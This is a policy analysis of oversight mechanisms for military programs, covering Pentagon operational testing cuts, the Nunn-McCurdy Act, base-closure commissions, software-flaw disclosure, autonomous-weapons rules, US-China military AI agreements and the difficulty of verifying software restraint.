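Congress could better judge the request for DAWG if someone outside the program reported on its drones. The Pentagon has an office for such reports, and the government has tried several other ways to make weak programs easier to stop. It designed most of these measures for large, public weapons programs with a price per unit, so they often don't cover offensive cyber tools or classified drones.

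### An independent testing office

The operational testing office, DOT&E, assesses programs for the Secretary of Defense and Congress, because program managers would otherwise be the only ones judging their own results. Congress created it in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun failed its tests.

For each program on its oversight list, the office approves a plan for operational testing, in which troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, and then reports the results. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, an advocacy group that monitors Pentagon spending, explains that these tests show whether a weapon would be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its specifications. A major program can't enter full production until the office has reported, but it can go ahead even if the report is bad.

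The office's influence therefore depends on whether someone with more power wants to use its findings. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York because operational tests had shown too little improvement to justify the cost. In 2001 critical findings about the V-22 led to repairs, and the program continued.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense memo ordering the cuts, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's civilian posts before and after the cuts.

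| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the original staff go as high as 126. Cyber testing has nearly recovered, but the office closed a separate unit that covered emerging technologies, among other subjects.

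The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. Even with the shorter list and the restored posts, the workload rose from about three programs per civilian post to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they were covering kinds of weapons they did not know well.

Hegseth has defended taking more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in combat, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This is a reasonable argument if troops would otherwise wait years for something they need now. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the staff cuts might weaken the testing office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO has not confirmed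 that any weapon has reached troops with a problem the smaller office missed, but a smaller office would also be less likely to discover such a case.

To protect the office, Congress required the Secretary in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act to request enough money for it to do its job, but the next budget request for operational testing was two-thirds smaller. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, members of the armed services committees wrote that the Pentagon was not meeting the requirement. They also complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. The testing office's independence is limited because the Secretary controls its staff and budget requests and also answers for the programs it criticizes.

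Programs can also avoid the testing office's oversight. The "middle tier" of acquisition is a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts. The office's staff fear that the military services could use this route to escape testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly cover middle-tier and classified programs. Such a change could matter for DAWG, which keeps its results secret.

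Involving testers earlier could make testing more useful, because a program is easier to change before its design is fixed. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for doing so. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter, the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of the 13.

### New decision makers and budget control

Another measure is to have someone new decide at each funding stage. A person who did not approve the program has no earlier choice to defend, which should reduce the responsibility effect that Staw reported. Large weapons programs already have formal decision points before technical risk reduction, engineering development and production, but the same office can approve all three.

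Some evidence for this measure comes from banking. In a 1997 study of 132 California banks over nine years, Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. The new managers may have been less attached to the loans. They may also have wanted to report the losses early, while they could still blame their predecessors. Either tendency would help end a bad program, but the wish to report losses early could also lead a new manager to end a good one.

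A newcomer who relies on the program's own reports may repeat their predecessor's mistake. Bringing in someone new works better when that person also has independent test results, so cutting the testing office weakens this measure too. A service can also undermine it by appointing someone whose next promotion depends on the officers who started the program.

Central control over budgets could counter the military services' preference for their own priorities. The Pentagon's research and engineering office is supposed to coordinate technology spending, but GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) found that it has no legal authority to certify the services' budgets. With that authority, the office could formally judge whether a service's proposed budget supported department-wide priorities, and so influence the budget before it reached Congress. GAO asked Congress to consider granting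 this authority.

Certification might not restrain military AI. The research office promotes new technology, and its head, Emil Michael, has indicated that the department might cut conventional weapons to protect drone spending. An office with his priorities could use certification to make a reluctant service spend more on AI. Certification could prevent duplication, but it would end weak AI projects only if the certifier were willing to reject work in its own field.

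### Forced review of cost overruns

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 makes it harder for officials to continue an expensive program without deciding to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the Pentagon must notify Congress of a "significant" breach if a major program's cost per unit has risen 15 percent above its latest approved estimate or 30 percent above its original one. The thresholds for a "critical" breach are 25 and 50 percent.

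After a critical breach, the Pentagon must explain the cause of the overrun and, within 60 days, either end the program or certify that it is essential to national security. Since 2009, the law has presumed that the program will end unless the Secretary certifies it, which reverses the usual default of continuing a program when nobody acts.

In practice, certification usually lets the program continue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counted 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. According to POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, only four of these programs ended through the law. That is 11 percent of all the breaches, or 17 percent of the critical ones if all four were critical. The second figure is close to the historical cancellation rate for major weapons programs, a little under one in five, so a critical breach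 does not seem to make cancellation much more likely.

One program that survived is Sentinel, a new nuclear missile (not the 1960s missile defense of the same name). The defense secretary certified it after its cost rose by 81 percent. Officials may certify such programs to protect them, or because the country needs the weapon and has no cheaper choice. The law requires officials to state a reason, but the department that wants the program still makes the decision.

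Counting terminations also leaves out any effect the law has before a breach. A manager who fears an embarrassing report to Congress may control costs earlier or start with a more honest estimate. There were 74 breaches in the 13 years from 1997, or 5.7 a year, according to GAO testimony reprinted by DefenceTalk (2011). The average fell to 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. Better management could explain the fall, but the growth of faster purchasing routes that the law doesn't cover may also have contributed.

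The Pentagon could once easily get around the law by approving a higher cost estimate and measuring later increases against that. Congress closed this loophole in fiscal 2006 by requiring the Pentagon to also measure increases against the original estimate.

Because the law measures cost per unit, it can still force a review when the Pentagon spends less than planned, but not when it spends more. Suppose a program spends $10 billion on development and plans to buy 100 aircraft for $100 million each. The total is $20 billion, or $200 million per aircraft. If the Pentagon buys only 50, the total falls to $15 billion, but the cost per aircraft rises to $300 million, which is a critical breach and forces a review. If it buys 200, the total rises to $30 billion, but the cost per aircraft falls to $150 million, so the law requires no review even if the extra aircraft are useless.

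Offensive cyber and AI programs mostly fall outside the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which covers only the largest programs and excludes highly sensitive classified ones. The law also measures cost per unit, and software has no natural unit because another copy costs almost nothing. DAWG's budget request could grow 240-fold without a breach, since the law doesn't measure an office's total spending. A missed performance target would be a better trigger for these programs, but officials would have to set the target before the money was spent.

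### Package votes on base closures

Congress has successfully limited its own power over military bases. Each base matters a great deal to the members who represent it and little to anyone else, so members tend to support one another's bases. A 1977 law made closures so slow and public that the Pentagon closed almost no major bases for the next decade.

In this invented example, a legislature has five members, each with a weak program in their district. Each program costs 10, split equally among the five districts, and brings 7 to its home district. If the members protect one another's programs, all five survive, and each district gains 7 but pays 10, for a net loss of 3. If one member gives up a program alone, that member's district loses another 5, because it forgoes 7 and saves only 2. But if the members vote on ending all five programs together, each does better by accepting, because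 their district avoids the loss of 3.

The 1990 base closure law let Congress reject base closures only as a complete list. The Pentagon proposed the list based on published criteria and the size of the force it expected to need. An independent commission held hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The president then had to accept or return the whole list. Once he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of them, which he could veto.

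Five rounds of military base closures between 1988 and 2005 shut more than 100 major bases, and Congress never rejected a list. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's list. Members could publicly oppose closing a local base while knowing that the list would probably survive.

The commissions also had problems. Communities hired lobbyists to get bases removed from the list. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the list but tried to keep jobs at two large maintenance depots, in California and Texas, by turning the work over to private companies there. This angered many members of Congress and helped delay the next round for a decade. The cost of carrying out the 2005 round rose from an expected $21 billion to about $35 billion, which greatly reduced the savings. Congress then refused several requests for another round, and without its agreement there could be no package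 vote to overcome local interests.

A similar commission for weapons could work for programs that survive mainly because they provide local jobs. It would probably have helped Cheney cancel the V-22, though it is less clear that cancellation would have benefited the country, since the V-22 proved useful.

Weapons are also harder to compare than bases. A commission can check how much unused space several shipyards have, but it has no common measure for a drone, a satellite and a hacking tool. It would need access to secret results, and Congress would have to accept a list whose reasons most members could not read. The services could influence the list too, and if Halperin is right about what organizations defend, they would offer the programs they care about least. A service can also restart a canceled drone under another name the following year, whereas a closed base is hard to reopen.

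The reconciliation request would have had nearly the opposite effect by putting DAWG's money in a package that legislators could not easily reject in part. Package votes can therefore end or protect programs, depending on who chooses the contents and what happens if the vote fails.

### Disclosing software flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process addresses a conflict between agencies that want to keep software flaws secret and agencies that want them fixed. When one agency finds a flaw, other parts of the government get a say in whether to tell the software's maker.

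Under a 2017 White House charter, an agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other members, which have five working days to say whether the flaw concerns them. If they disagree about what to do, a review board tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it votes, and a member that loses can appeal to more senior officials. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board is supposed to reconsider it every year.

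The board has ten members: the departments of Defense, Justice, State, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, plus the CIA, the office of the director of national intelligence and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command. Several members have good reasons to favor disclosure. Commerce, for example, works with technology companies, and Energy is concerned with the power grid. The board includes no companies or members of the public.

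The yearly review matters because a flaw that was once worth keeping secret may later need to be disclosed. Suppose a secret flaw is worth 10 a year to the government, and a rival who found it would cause damage of 200. If the chance of a rival finding it is 4 percent a year, the expected damage is 8, and keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile. At 10 percent, the expected damage is 20, and the government should disclose it. By speeding up searches, AI could raise this chance enough that the government should disclose many flaws that are now worth keeping.

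The public record is limited. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had previously decided to keep, which is evidence that reviews sometimes change a decision. But it did not report how many flaws it kept, so outsiders can't calculate the share it disclosed. In 2015 the NSA put its own share at 91 percent. Such a share is a poor measure of risk, because one flaw in Windows, such as the one behind EternalBlue, can matter more than a hundred in rarely used programs.

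Agencies can exempt some flaws from the process. The charter allows exceptions for agreements with foreign partners and companies, so an agency can buy a hacking tool under a contract that forbids disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California. It did not submit the method for review, saying it had bought the use of the tool but not the technical details. Publishing the number of flaws kept secret and the number exempted would show how much the process covers without identifying any of them.

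### Rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, sets rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to release the weapon, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

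Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Each review involves two undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Requiring specific people to sign a decision could raise b, the official's share of the cost in the earlier model. The reviews also give officials a chance to stop a weapon before users depend on it.

The directive has large gaps, however. It does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. It exempts some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military needs. The Pentagon does not publish a list of weapons that have passed or failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have stopped any weapons.

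At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous weapons at a pace not anticipated in the directive. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating," according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat, lessons from the war with Iran and the need for drones that hunt mines in the Strait of Hormuz. He also described a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, which would give a person very little time to decide.

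These examples support different rules for different risks, but not weaker review for every weapon. A mistake by a mine-hunting drone is likely to do much less harm than one by a drone that searches for people. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a limited update and points to disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A vague definition makes a rule easier to avoid, because a program's managers can describe its product as an aid to a human operator.

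The Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it without Congress's approval, though a law requires it to tell Congress about changes. The organizations that would use the weapons are also growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials issued new deadlines for the command two months after Hegseth proposed it. Its leaders would know a lot about autonomous weapons and have an interest in how strict the rules are.

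Suppliers can set rules too. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Michael told the Senate that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses such as battlefield management and weapons development, and that other large companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The White House later overruled the designation for Anthropic's work with the NSA, and the new contract restricts the processing of data on Americans. A company can limit some uses if the government needs its product enough. But the Pentagon can often buy from a competitor, so one company's refusal may not change what the military does.

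### Agreements between states

An agreement with a rival addresses the best argument for building a harmful weapon, which is that the rival will build it anyway. The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, the convention's review conference failed to authorize negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

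The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and the parties will decide afterward whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat who presided called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. A draft gives supporters a specific text to defend, but any party can still block it at the end because adoption requires consensus.

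Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the main military powers. This might discourage some countries from buying autonomous weapons, but it would do little to change US fears about Russia or China. The United States has also become less favorable to such measures. Breaking Defense reported that it supported an earlier UN resolution on these weapons, which passed by 164 votes to five. It declined to support a more recent one, which 156 states backed, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The United States and China also did not join a declaration on the responsible use of military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

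The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, Reuters reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

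After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but he also described the understanding as covering "major" military actions. The first wording could restrict a small drone that chooses its own target, while the second might apply only to the decision to start an attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

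Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding and that US companies needed to keep their lead. These positions are compatible because a promise to involve people in decisions does not limit how many drones or AI systems either side builds. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for measures that prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on new technology. Such measures could make a crisis safer even if budgets kept growing.

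### Why software is hard to verify

In the arms-race game from the theory section, restraint can last if each state expects the other to catch it cheating. Let d be how much a state values next year's result compared with this year's, and q the chance each year that its rival discovers the cheating. A cheater gains 1 a year until discovery and loses 1 a year afterward. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

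q ≥ (1 − d) / d

If a state values next year 90 percent as much as this year, a detection chance of about 11 percent a year is enough to deter cheating, so verification doesn't have to be perfect. But if secret cheating brings 5 a year instead of 1, the required chance rises to about 56 percent.

Even modest detection of violations is difficult with software. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images and check how many warheads a missile carries, but a drone that needs a person's approval to attack can look exactly like one that doesn't. The owner could also install a different version of the software hours after an inspection. Copies are easy to hide, and inspectors can't learn everything a modern AI model will do by reading its code.

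Inspections could also make the inspected tools ineffective. A state that shows an inspector its hacking tools reveals the flaws they use, which a rival can then fix. A state that shows its targeting software may reveal how to fool it. Either state has a legitimate reason to refuse inspections, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

"Human control" is especially hard to check. An inspector could confirm that a drone's control station has an approval button, but not that the operator thinks before pressing it. If a system proposes 200 targets an hour, one operator has 18 seconds for each. Tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack would help, but they would provide evidence only after a war had started, and militaries would be reluctant to share them.

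States can more easily verify some related commitments, such as limiting the number of large drones, keeping AI out of particular nuclear systems, or notifying each other of major tests. They could also agree not to attack certain targets, such as hospitals or nuclear command networks. Victims can observe a violation of such an agreement even if they can't inspect the weapon, though identifying the attacker would remain a problem in cyberspace.

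### How organizations weaken agreements

Military organizations can influence an agreement before anyone signs it. They supply much of the technical advice on what a government can safely give up, and they can ask for a definition that excludes their own programs. For example, China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can supervise it or shut it off after release. Breaking Defense points out that this lets China support a ban that would leave out nearly every system a military might want. Chinese officials may have chosen the definition because they object only to the most extreme weapons, but it still protects the rest.

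Organizations can also demand something in return for supporting a restraint. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs accepted a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but only on the condition that the country pursue an ambitious program of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States went on to conduct hundreds of underground tests. An agreement on autonomous weapons could similarly lead to more spending on whatever it allowed, such as defensive systems or software that only recommends targets.

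Once an agreement is in place, an organization can still move work into a permitted category, interpret an exception broadly or withhold information from the people who check compliance. Secrecy makes all of this easier. The Soviet biological weapons program, for example, grew after the government had signed a treaty against it. An agreement is harder to weaken if outside officials whose careers don't depend on the program can inspect it.

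### The case against restraint

Restraint can leave a country worse off if its rival does not reciprocate, as in the arms-race game. The United States lost little militarily when it unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969, because it still had nuclear weapons. Giving up a weapon that has no substitute would be riskier. If drones do cause more than half of the casualties in Ukraine, an army that gave them up could not rely on a rival's promise to do the same.

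Restraint can also remove safer options. A president who can't order a cyber operation might choose an airstrike, and a navy without mine-hunting drones would have to send sailors to find the mines. An autonomous interceptor could save a city. Rules based only on how much a machine does by itself would treat these uses as more suspect than an ordinary bomb, even if they killed fewer people.

Any method of stopping bad programs will also stop some good ones. Suppose a review stops 80 percent of bad programs but also mistakenly stops 20 percent of good ones. Each good program benefits the country by 40 units, and each bad one harms it by 20 units. The table shows the results for 100 programs.

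| Good programs among the 100 | Bad programs stopped | Good programs stopped | Loss avoided | Benefit lost | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 800 | 400 | +400 |
| 70 | 24 | 14 | 480 | 560 | −80 |

At the same accuracy, the review helps when half of the programs are good but does harm when 70 percent are. If better tests halved the number of good programs it misjudges, the review would produce a gain of 200 in the 70 percent case. This is a strong argument for improving information before tightening rules, but nobody knows what share of real offensive cyber and AI programs is good.

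Long testing also has a drawback, because Ukraine reportedly updates its drones every two weeks, and a weapon tested for a year could be out of date before it was approved. For a cheap drone under close human control, sending a few hundred to troops and fixing the faults they find may be sensible. That approach is much more dangerous for a weapon that selects human targets or a hacking tool that can spread by itself, because the first serious fault could kill civilians or shut down hospitals before anyone could fix it.
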